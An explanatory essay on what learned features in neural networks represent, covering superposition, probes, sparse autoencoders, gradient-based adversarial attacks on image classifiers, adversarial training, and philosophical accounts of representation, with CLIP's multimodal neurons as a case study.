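# What learned features in neural networks represent, and how adversarial inputs exploit them

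## Background: how networks encode inputs and how a small change can mislead them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. An image classifier takes in a picture's pixel values and returns a score for each category on a fixed list. A language model takes in text and returns a score for each word or word fragment that might come next. Between input and output, a network computes many intermediate quantities. Some of these rise and fall with recognisable things, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's snout, or a sentence being in French. Researchers call these quantities features but disagree about what they represent. Some hold that trained networks come to represent many of the concepts people use. Others hold that networks learn statistical patterns in the data that predict the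 right answer, whether or not people can perceive or name them.

Adversarial inputs are evidence in that dispute. If a change too small for a person to notice makes a classifier label a dog as an ostrich, the classifier cannot be relying on exactly the same cues as a person. What else we can conclude depends on how the change acts inside the network.

### From an input to a vector of activations

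A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels reaches a network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. A layer of the network consists of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums the products, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals by zero and leaves positive ones alone. The resulting number is the unit's activation. A unit with weights 1, −0.5 and 2, a constant of zero, and inputs 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 has an activation of 0.55. For the whole layer at once,

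$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b)$$

where x is the list of inputs, W holds the weights of all the units, b holds their constants and h is the list of activations. The next layer takes h as its input, and so on up to the output. Language models work on the same principle, except that they first cut the text into fragments and look up a list of numbers for each one.

The list h is a vector, so it marks a point in a space with one dimension per entry. In ResNet-18, a common image classifier, this space has 512 dimensions just before the output. In Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, it has 4,096.

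Early attempts to interpret these spaces took one unit at a time. Researchers found the images that activated a unit most strongly and looked for what they had in common. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues tried the same thing with random directions. A direction v is a weighted mixture of units, and the reading along it is the dot product of v and h, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The images with the highest readings along a random direction looked just as closely related as the images that most excited a single unit. Szegedy and his colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning, rather than the individual units. Their result also shows that a set of similar images is weak evidence for a feature, because random directions produced such sets and nobody had any reason to think those directions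 stood for anything.

The case for directions rests on more than such rows. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that every unit in the next layer begins by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can pick out a property stored along a direction in a single step. A property stored in some more tangled way would take several layers to recover. They also cite an older result about word vectors, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". The general claim goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis:

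$$h(x) \approx \sum_{j} a_j(x)\, v_j$$

Here each v is the direction of one feature, and each a is that feature's strength for the input x. The idea that networks encode inputs this way is still a hypothesis, and Elhage and his co-authors themselves call it a substantial claim.

The word "feature" has two meanings here. An internal feature is a pattern of activations, usually a direction, that the network computes and uses. An input feature is a measurable property of the input, such as the average brightness of a picture, written as a function from inputs to numbers. The strength of an internal feature may follow the value of an input feature closely or only loosely.

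A layer can hold more internal features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions that are all at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Elhage and his co-authors showed superposition in a network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually active together, the trained network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it stored all five as the points of a pentagon. Sparsity makes superposition practical because features that are rarely active are rarely active at the same time. When they are, they can interfere, meaning that the activity of one feature changes the reading of another.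 Superposition in the full sense requires that a decoder can still approximately recover the strength of each feature.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

Researchers who already know which property they are looking for can train a probe. They run labelled inputs through the network (sentences in French and in other languages, for example), record the activations at one layer, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the label from those activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, so its weights define a direction. If the probe does well on sentences outside its training set, a weighted sum can extract the information from that layer, though the network itself may not use it.

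Steering tests for use. During a run of the network, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the activations,

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and watches the output. If a push along the "French" direction makes a language model continue in French, the later layers evidently read that direction. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, list language, the state of a board game and geographic location among the properties that researchers have located as directions, and they take the success of such interventions as confirmation that networks compute with them. A caution applies to large values of α, which can push activations to places that no ordinary input reaches. The output then reveals what the later layers do with an unusual vector, and that may differ from the direction's everyday role.

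Both methods need someone to name the property or choose the direction beforehand. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a small network trained to rebuild a layer's activations out of a few parts at a time. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, set out the plain version. An encoder turns the activation vector h into a longer list of strengths z, and a decoder adds up directions d in proportion to those strengths:

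$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b), \qquad \hat h = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. With λ at 0.1, a part active at strength 2 adds 0.2 to the loss, so it lowers the total loss only if it cuts the squared error by more than 0.2. Most strengths therefore end up at zero for any given input. Without the second term, the autoencoder could copy h without decomposing it usefully, because z has more entries than h. Each direction d is a dictionary feature.

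Developers have applied the method to large models. Anthropic extracted millions of dictionary features from Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and OpenAI did similar work on GPT-4, as Bereska's group recounts. But the loss favours directions that reconstruct activations using only a few at a time, and it contains no term for human concepts. People name these directions afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them. A dictionary feature is therefore a candidate for an internal feature, and a further test, such as steering, is needed to show whether the network uses it.

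### Adversarial perturbations and how to find them

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to alter the model's output while the correct answer stays the same. To keep the correct answer fixed, researchers limit the size of the change. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), and its meaning depends on how size is measured. Under the maximum norm, ε caps the change to each single value. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Under the Euclidean norm, ε caps the square root of the sum of squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot if the others stay the same. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one.

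The standard way to search for such a change is projected gradient descent. Training computes how the loss, a measure of the model's error, varies with each weight, and then changes the weights to reduce it. The attack leaves the weights alone and changes the image to increase the loss:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model and compute the loss for the correct label.
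3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the input, which tells for every pixel value whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss.
4. Move every value by a fixed step α, upward where the gradient is positive and downward where it is negative.
5. Pull back any value that has left the budget, or the range of valid pixel values, to the nearest permitted one. This is the projection.
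6. Return to step 2 until the steps run out.

In one line, with Π for the projection and L for the loss,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

If a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of 8 and a step of 2, and the gradient keeps the same sign, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection holds it there. If the sign flips later, the value can come back down. Using only the sign lets every pixel move by the full step, however small its gradient. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives this as the reason the sign suits a maximum-norm budget. Stevinson's team use 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget, and five restarts, which is fairly typical. A failed search does not prove that an image is safe, since another starting point or a better attack might succeed.

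Szegedy and his co-authors found such perturbations before this method existed. In 2013 they used a slower optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would give an image a chosen wrong label, and they found one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065, and the network classified all the altered pictures they displayed as "ostrich". Random noise was much less effective. On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits barely readable still left about half of the classifications correct, while perturbations less than a tenth as strong left none correct.

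The perturbations also transferred, meaning that a change made for one model could fool another. Images built to fool one two-layer network, with a distortion of 0.065, caused 20.3% errors in a second network of a different size. Random noise of 0.1 caused no errors in that second network. Szegedy's group suggested that adversarial images lie in rare "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit.

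### Why many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that small changes can mislead networks because the networks are too close to linear. This explanation was simpler than what many people suspected at the time, which was that networks were too irregular, bending sharply between one training example and the next.

Consider a single linear unit that reads a whole photograph, with 150,528 inputs and a weight of size 0.01 on each, some positive and some negative. Let every value move by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If each value goes up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, all the changes push the total the same way:

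$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{255} \approx 5.9$$

If each value moves by the same amount but with a random sign, most of the pushes cancel. The typical shift then depends on the square root of the number of values, which is about 388, and comes to 388 × 0.01 / 255, or about 0.015. Every pixel has changed by the same amount in both cases, and the aligned change has moved the unit 388 times as far. For a sense of scale, if pixel values differed independently between photographs with a standard deviation of a quarter of their range, an ordinary change of photograph would move this unit by about 1. (Real neighbouring pixels vary together, so that is only a rough yardstick.)

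In general, changing each of n inputs by at most ε can shift a weighted sum by up to ε × m × n, where m is the average size of the weights. The possible shift therefore grows with n even when the maximum-norm limit ε stays fixed. This also explains why random noise has little effect, since its expected effect on a weighted sum is zero.

The same argument also suggested an attack, the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient, which amounts to projected gradient descent with a single step. For a linear model, this is exactly the worst possible change of that size. A linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate had a 99% error rate after such a step. The step size was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is plainly visible, although people can still read the digits. These MNIST images have only 784 values, so by the same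 argument they should need a larger step than photographs. On a photograph, a step of 0.007 was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a deep network.

Real networks are only partly like this unit. In many image classifiers, a first-layer unit reads a small patch of the picture, so no single sum covers all 150,528 values and the effects have to build up from layer to layer. Each ReLU also switches between passing its input on and blocking it, and every switch changes the slope of the network's response. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found a way to compute exactly where the slope changes along a straight line between two inputs. They applied it to lines from an image to its fast-gradient-sign counterpart, in networks for MNIST and for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten categories). The lines crossed many linear pieces, typically more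 than lines of the same length in random directions. The gradient along the way differed from the starting gradient by more than 250% on average, whereas in a network that was linear near the image it would have stayed the same.

That seriously weakens the literal version of the argument, in which the slope at the image stays a good guide over the whole perturbation. It does less to weaken the idea that small changes accumulate. If the attacker in the worked example gets only 55% of the signs right, the right signs outnumber the wrong ones by a tenth of the total, and the unit shifts by 0.59, still nearly forty times the shift from random signs. An attack can therefore do well with a poor estimate of the slope, and projected gradient descent recomputes the slope at every step.

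Accumulation explains how tiny changes can have a large effect, but not which patterns in the image the weights respond to. One candidate is non-robust features, which predict the label on ordinary data but become uninformative or misleading under a small perturbation. Another is interference between internal features in superposition.

### Adversarial training and present robustness

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which means training the network on perturbed inputs with their correct labels. For each batch of images the procedure first attacks the network in its current state, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed images. Written as a single objective, it seeks weights θ that keep the worst loss within the budget low on average:

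$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

In practice, training approximates the inner maximum with a few attack steps, which adds computation to every round. Networks trained this way are called robust models, and those trained in the ordinary way are called standard models.

Goodfellow and his co-authors made an early version practical by mixing clean images and fast-gradient-sign images in equal parts. On MNIST, the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise, as the cancellation in the worked example would predict. The adversarially trained network's wrong answers still had an average confidence of 81.4%. Sotoudeh and Thakur later found that adversarially trained networks cross up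 to five times fewer linear pieces than standard ones for the same change of input. They are therefore more linear near the data, which counts against the explanation that excess linearity caused the vulnerability.

Weak attacks can make a defence look better than it is, so researchers now mostly report accuracy under a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes this set as two automatically tuned versions of projected gradient descent, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack and Square Attack. Square Attack uses no gradients, so a defence that only hides its gradients gives little protection against it. *RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks image classifiers by such tests. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, its standard model classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and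 0.00% of attacked ones. The best robust model in the table, from 2024, classifies 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones correctly.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean-image accuracy of 186 robust models from the leaderboard with that of standard models of the same or a similar design.

| Images and budget | Robust models | Mean accuracy, clean | Mean accuracy, attacked | Mean clean accuracy against standard counterpart |
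|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | −7.59 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | −3.50 points |
| CIFAR-100, maximum norm 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | −17.47 points |
| ImageNet, maximum norm 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | −8.52 points |

The averages mix models from 2018 with much better ones from 2024, the year of the newest entry. About half of the comparisons use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. With only exact matches, the gap on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small pictures, in a hundred categories) shrinks to about 14 points. Bunzel also reports 75.28% accuracy under attack for one CIFAR-10 model, while RobustBench lists 73.10%, possibly because RobustBench lowers a score when someone finds a stronger attack.

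ImageNet is a harder test than CIFAR-10 because it has a thousand categories of full-sized photographs. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of four strong robust classifiers on ImageNet when an attack can change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255, half the limit used for CIFAR-10. The weakest, a ResNet-101, classifies 71.0% of clean images correctly and 42.2% under AutoAttack. The strongest, a Swin-L, drops from 79.7% to 62.3%.

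This robustness is also narrow. When Croce's team added heavy fog to CIFAR-10 images, the standard model classified 74.4% correctly, while three robust models scored between 22.0% and 38.8%. Adversarial training does help on average across all the corruptions they used. All these percentages are for image classifiers and do not carry over to multimodal models, which take both images and text.

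## What it would take for a feature to represent a human concept

A researcher might name a direction in a late layer of an image classifier "dog" because photographs of dogs activate it most strongly. Closer study might then show that the activation depends on fur texture, so it is low for a hairless dog and high for a bear. People who disagree about whether this network has a dog feature may simply be using the word "feature" differently.

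### Four uses of the word "feature"

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, use the word for input features, such as how furry a picture looks. A feature is useful, in their terms, to the extent that it rises and falls with the correct label. With y = 1 for a dog and y = −1 for anything else, the usefulness of a feature f is

$$\rho(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right]$$

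where E is the average over the data, and f has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose a set of 100 photographs contains 50 dogs, and that fur is visible on 48 of the dogs and on 2 of the other things. Let f be 1 where there is fur and −1 where there is none. Fur and label agree on 96 photographs and disagree on 4, which gives a usefulness of 0.92.

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" for parts of the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, directions, and the nodes of circuits (sub-networks that account for a particular behaviour), and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. The word can also mean a dictionary feature. A sparse autoencoder trained on this layer might return the fur direction whole, or separate directions for curly, short and wiry fur. Williams,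 Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the number of parts and how fine they are depend on the experimenter's choices, and that researchers have no principled way to choose between the results. They doubt there is a single correct decomposition. People also use "feature" for the property they have in mind, which here is being a dog.

A claim about a feature can be true in one of these senses and false in another. "The feature is present in this photograph of a hairless dog" is true if the feature is the property of being a dog, but false if it is the fur function. "Adding the feature to the activations makes the classifier answer 'dog'" may be true of the direction, but it can't be true of the property, because a property can't be added to a list of numbers. "The feature predicts the label" is true of the fur function on the 100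 photographs, but on a set of half hairless dogs and half bears, the same function has a usefulness of −1.

Philosophers have a standard distinction between the vehicle, which is the internal part that does the representing, and the content, which is what it stands for. Williams and colleagues recommend the distinction because it separates research into what a model represents from research into which parts of it do the representing. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares ideas of representation across four disciplines, similarly advises computer scientists to specify which concept they mean by "representation", since several are legitimate.

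The assumption that networks represent concepts as directions could also be wrong. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which linear features are the best way to represent every concept. The evidence from probes, steering and sparse autoencoders supports only a weaker version. A network might therefore represent dogs without having a dog direction, so failing to find one would not show that the network doesn't represent dogs.

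### Information, use and misrepresentation

Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, wants a stricter sense, in which saying that a network represents a property helps explain what the network does. She takes three criteria from the philosophy of cognitive science. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting the property. She regards these criteria as building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient.

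The information criterion has an exact form:

$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z before observing the activations h, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe that predicts Z well shows that h contains information about Z, because the probe's expected loss can never fall below H(Z | h). In the 100 photographs, half of which show dogs, the uncertainty about "dog" is 1 bit. Knowing whether a photograph shows fur reduces this to 0.24 bits, so a direction that follows fur perfectly carries 0.76 bits about dogs. It also carries a full bit about fur, and probably some information about grass and leads, since these often appear in photographs of dogs. The criterion is therefore easy to meet, and many properties will meet it at once.

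To test whether a network uses information about a property, Harding proposes changing the activations. The change must reduce the information available to every successful probe that could plausibly resemble how later layers read the property, while leaving probes for other properties almost unaffected. If the network was using the information, its output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a language model must continue "the man with the children", and gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". If removing the information about number shifts this to 50% each, the model was using it. A shift to 99% "was" and 1% "were" would not be evidence of that, even if "was" is a worse answer.

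On the 100 photographs, this test cannot separate dogs from fur. Erasing the direction's information about fur also erases its information about dogs, and nobody can erase only the information about dogs, because any reliable reading of fur will still predict dogs. Harding accepts that one pattern of activations can carry several contents, and that real experiments will only approximate the requirement to leave everything else unchanged. To separate dogs from fur, the experimenter needs photographs that show one without the other.

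To illustrate misrepresentation, Harding imagines that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that someone proposes this is because BERT represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the experimenter changes the activations until the probes classify the word as a noun, again with as little other change as possible. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activations had misrepresented the word. This differs from not representing parts of speech at all, which would leave no information to correct.

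In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) rejects the requirement that a representation be able to misrepresent. A map of Toronto that has only the highways right works as well as a perfect map for a driver who stays on the highways. A driver who reads a perfect map with the compass reversed will reliably go wrong. Accuracy alone therefore does not explain success, and Yetman sees no reason to make the possibility of error part of the definition of representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) keeps the requirement, holding that anything that can represent must also be able to misrepresent.

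Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state to represent something: the state carries information about the thing, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. The last condition prevents a state from representing everything it carries information about. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody's route depends on the ink, so the map does not represent it. Harding and Yetman disagree about whether a representation has to be capable of error, but both allow that it can be wrong about some inputs.

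### Choosing between "dog" and "fur"

Philosophers have had the same difficulty in saying what a frog's neural activity represents. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, which in its normal surroundings are flies and also food, and the neural activity behind the snap correlates with all three. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, picks the correlation that explains how the system came to perform its task, and to perform it robustly. He also gives a practical test, which he describes as fallible. A good candidate is the correlation that would most increase the chance of success if it were stronger, and most decrease it if it were weaker.

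Suppose the fur direction alone decides whether the classifier answers "dog". The classifier gets 96 of the 100 photographs right when the reading correlates perfectly with fur, and would get all 100 right if it correlated perfectly with dogs. Under Shea's test, "dog" is therefore the better candidate for what the direction represents, even though the direction responds to fur, and a low reading for a hairless dog counts as a mistake about dogs. But suppose the direction sits earlier in the network and also contributes to the answers "cat" and "bear". A reading that correlated perfectly with dogs would then make those answers less accurate, so "fur" becomes the better candidate.

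Shea reasons similarly about ALCOVE, a small network that sorts objects into categories. Activity in one of its hidden nodes makes it more probable that certain visual features are present, that the network has encountered a particular object, and that the object belongs to a certain category. The test can't be used to choose between the object and the category, because a tighter link between the node's activity and either one would improve the sorting equally. Shea takes the node to represent the object, because an account that runs from visual features to objects to categories explains more of how the network sorts.

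The philosopher Frances Egan objects that this account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element, and Shea has addressed the objection in a reply to his critics. In the book he maintains that causal explanations hold whatever anyone's interests are, and that if they did not, every science would have the same problem. The dog example still gives Egan's objection some force, because training rewarded agreement with a set of labels, and somebody has to decide whether that amounts to a task of recognising dogs.

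### What a match with a human concept adds

A feature must satisfy more than these conditions to match a human concept, because a network can meet them all for a property that has no name. Harding expects some of the properties researchers must control for to be "quite 'alien'", with no obvious link to existing concepts. Under Shea's test, a direction can also have the content "dog" even if it misclassifies every hairless dog.

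One requirement is coverage. Over a wide range of cases, including drawings, puppies, hairless breeds and dogs seen from behind, the reading should be high where people would say "dog" and low where they would not. The other is invariance. Changes that make no difference to whether people call something a dog, such as a haircut, dimmer light or a slight shift in pixel values, should make little difference to the reading. If C(x) is 1 when people apply the concept to x, and g(x) is 1 when the reading passes some threshold, then

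$$\text{coverage: } g(x) = C(x), \qquad \text{invariance: } C(T(x)) = C(x) \;\Rightarrow\; g(T(x)) = g(x)$$

for nearly all cases x and changes T in a wide range.

In principle, coverage includes invariance, since an altered picture is just another picture. But ordinary test sets contain almost none of the pictures an attacker would construct, so a standard model can do very well on clean images and fail on every attacked one.

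The fur direction fails on coverage because it responds to bears and misses hairless dogs. It fails on invariance because shaving a poodle changes its response, even though the animal is still a dog. It might still pass the invariance test that adversarial training targets, because fur could still look like fur when each pixel value changes by 8/255. A match therefore requires more than resistance to small perturbations.

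People also use the same concept in different tasks. Harding ties representation to a particular task, which Yetman thinks is too narrow, since having a map of Toronto should explain how its owner gets between any two points in the city. Yetman's broader standard seems right for judging whether a feature matches a human concept. A direction that separates dogs from cars in one data set but is useless for any other task involving dogs would be a poor match. Any match will be a matter of degree, if only because people disagree about whether wolf hybrids are dogs.

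### Whether a statistical signal can also be a concept

People who doubt that networks learn concepts often say that networks learn statistical signal patterns, meaning any regularities in the data that predict the target. The usefulness formula measures how well a pattern predicts the target and has no term for human perception. Ilyas and colleagues remark that "a tail" or "ears" are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

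The definition allows a feature to be a human concept. People recognise tails, for example, and having a tail predicts the label "dog". If a classifier does learn a human concept by training on labels, that concept must also be a statistical signal pattern, because training rewards prediction. The two descriptions conflict only when someone says that a feature is *merely* a statistical signal, meaning that it predicts the label in the data but departs from the concept elsewhere. Experiments can test that claim by measuring the feature's coverage and invariance.

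Yetman makes a similar point about language models. Saying that they combine words according to word statistics in a body of text describes the problem they solve, but not whether they solve it with representations or by retrieving memorised patterns.

### The argument from adversarial inputs

Adversarial perturbations seem to offer a short way to show that a feature does not represent a concept C:

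1. A feature that represented C would not change when C does not change.
2. A tiny perturbation that leaves C as it was changes the feature.
3. Therefore, the feature does not represent C.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but premise 1 is too strong. It requires a feature to give the same reading for all dogs, so a feature that was right about one dog would have to be right about every dog. No representation with occasional errors could meet that standard, and both Harding and Yetman allow for such errors. Human vision would also fail it. Two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outward and the other has them pointing inward, but few people would conclude that vision does not represent length. People can also misjudge adversarial images they see only briefly.

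Defenders of the argument can reply that the network's errors differ in kind and extent. An illusion about length usually needs a special figure and produces a moderate error in length, but Szegedy and his colleagues found a successful perturbation for every image they tried. This suggests the weaker premise that a feature that represented C would, at least in most cases, stay nearly the same under changes too small for people to notice.

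Yetman's conditions give this version some support. Yetman counts behaviour as robust if it is insensitive to minor perturbations in the surrounding circumstances, including possible circumstances that the system never meets. A standard classifier is fairly insensitive to random noise but very sensitive to adversarially chosen perturbations of the same size, so whether its behaviour counts as robust depends on which possibilities matter. But Yetman's conditions are sufficient and perhaps not necessary, so a network that fails one may still represent dogs.

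It is also hard to compare how extensive human and network errors are, because nobody can run a gradient-based attack on a human brain. The known human illusions are only those that people happened to find, and there may be more. Even so, direct evidence from networks shows that almost every ordinary image is close to one that they get wrong.

Premise 2 needs more evidence than a changed label. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 8 for "dog" and 3 for "ostrich". A perturbation that raises the ostrich score to 11 changes the label, even if the dog score stays at 8. To establish the premise, a researcher has to measure the internal feature before and after the attack.

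Even if a perturbation changes the reading, it might not have changed the dog feature's own strength. Because of the interference that Stevinson and colleagues describe, it might have disturbed the reading through other active features. One can then still claim that the feature represents dogs, but only in a weak sense, because a later layer that reads along this direction receives the disturbed total.

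The premise also assumes that C itself stays the same. For small budgets this is safe for "dog", since people still give the image its original label. It is less safe for other candidates. The perturbation may have changed a faint pixel pattern that does predict dogs in the data, which is how Ilyas and colleagues interpret their experiments. In that case the feature responded correctly to a change in the pattern it tracks, and the argument shows that it represents something other than "dog", not that it represents nothing.

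With both premises repaired, the argument is good evidence that a feature does not closely match a human concept, because the feature fails on invariance. It is much weaker evidence against representation in Harding's or Shea's sense. Resisting every small perturbation would not establish a close match either, since a feature that does so might still be a fur detector.

### Patterns that the network's own processing creates

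If a perturbation works by changing a pattern that people cannot see, that pattern may be a real regularity in the data or just noise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argues that some of these patterns may instead be artefacts, meaning systematic, reproducible patterns that arise when an instrument or a processing method interacts with the world. Lens flare is one example. Another is the Doppler effect, which can make a naive listener think that a passing train's horn has changed its note. Someone who understands the effect can use the shift to work out the train's speed.

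Buckner's most exact example comes from signal processing. Engineers can add up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps from one value to another. The sum overshoots beside the jump, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot reliably indicates where the jump is, but the sum's value there differs from the signal's. On a heart trace, the overshoot might help to time the heartbeat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

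A classifier's layers may likewise reliably produce a pattern of activity in response to photographs of dogs, simply because of how they process images. The pattern would carry information about dogs, the later layers could use it, and an attacker could produce it without a dog. It could therefore meet Harding's three criteria and still correspond to nothing that a person would recognise in the scene. Buckner concludes that researchers should find out where such patterns come from before discarding or relying on them. Early image generators, for example, left faint checkerboards in their pictures, which researchers could reduce once they had traced them to an interaction between the generators' settings and the data.

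One objection is that "artefact" is hard to define. If it means an unwanted error, the label depends on the purpose, as Buckner concedes. The overshoot is an artefact for the person setting the pacemaker but not for the person timing the heartbeat. Defining artefacts by their origin avoids that problem but raises another. Many animals have four kinds of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that most people cannot. Buckner counts those contrasts as real patterns even though seeing them depends on the animal's receptors, so dependence on the observer cannot be enough to make something an artefact.

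The difference seems to be that the feathers reflect different light whether or not anything is looking, whereas a lens flare isn't part of the scene. Finding out which of these a classifier's pattern resembles takes further work. Buckner suggests applying many different methods to the same data, because a pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be produced by any one method. The transfer of perturbations between networks is some evidence of this kind, but networks with similar designs could also share artefacts.

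## What the features of vision models respond to

### One unit for a photograph, a drawing and a name

The best-known feature that responds to one thing in many forms comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP learned from pictures paired with text from the internet. One network turns a picture into a vector, another does the same for text, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the candidate label whose vector is closest to the picture's vector.

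Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied single units near the end of the picture network. One unit responds to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him, and pictures of the written word "spider". By comparison, a unit that detects people in Inception v1, an older classifier, responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text. The Spider-Man unit resembles cells that neuroscientists had found in the human brain, including one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her, and her written name.

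To see how common such units are, the team checked 50 from one layer and judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval: 64% to 88%). Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the other 6%. "Interpretable" means that a researcher could name what activates the unit, which is a much weaker requirement than matching a human concept.

Goh and colleagues looked most closely at a unit for Donald Trump. They sorted by hand about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Among images that raised its activation more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit also responds, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Similarly, a unit for Barack Obama responds to Michelle Obama, and a unit for morning responds to pictures of breakfast. Goh and colleagues therefore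 worry that the term "concept neurons" would lead people to overinterpret these units. They compare the units to topics, which group things that tend to come up together.

Most of the people CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a summary of the same research, adds that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although nobody could find a unit for the city. OpenAI suspects that the information lies along a direction or in some more complicated pattern.

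### Dictionary features in newer models

Researchers can search for such directions with sparse autoencoders. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied them to a larger CLIP model and scored each dictionary feature by how similar the images that activate it are. The score is the average similarity of all pairs of images in a large set, with the most weight on pairs in which both images activate the feature strongly. Some features with very high scores respond to close-up pictures of koalas or to hockey. At each of five points in the network, the best original unit scored 0.01. With one type of autoencoder, the best dictionary feature scored at least 0.57, even when the autoencoder had no more features than the layer had units.

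The way the score is calculated probably explains part of that gap. It rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest counts as 0 and the highest as 1. An original unit in this model can take positive or negative values, so a typical image gets a middling weight, and the score mostly measures how alike random photographs are. A dictionary feature avoids this problem because it is zero for most images. The comparison also covers only the highest-scoring units and features, so we can't use it to judge what a typical dictionary feature is like.

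People mostly agree with the score. In a study with 71 participants and 1,000 questions, people saw two sets of images and chose the one that seemed more focused on a single thing. The majority answer matched the score in 79.0% of cases. Agreement rose from 55.7% when the two sets' scores were less than 0.1 apart to 93.5% when they were more than 0.8 apart. This confirms that the images look alike, but Szegedy and his colleagues also got similar-looking images from random directions. Steering provides better evidence. The same study fixed the strength of one dictionary feature at every position in a picture and passed the result to LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. It reports that this can insert the feature's concept into LLaVA's answers or suppress it, so the later processing uses the direction.

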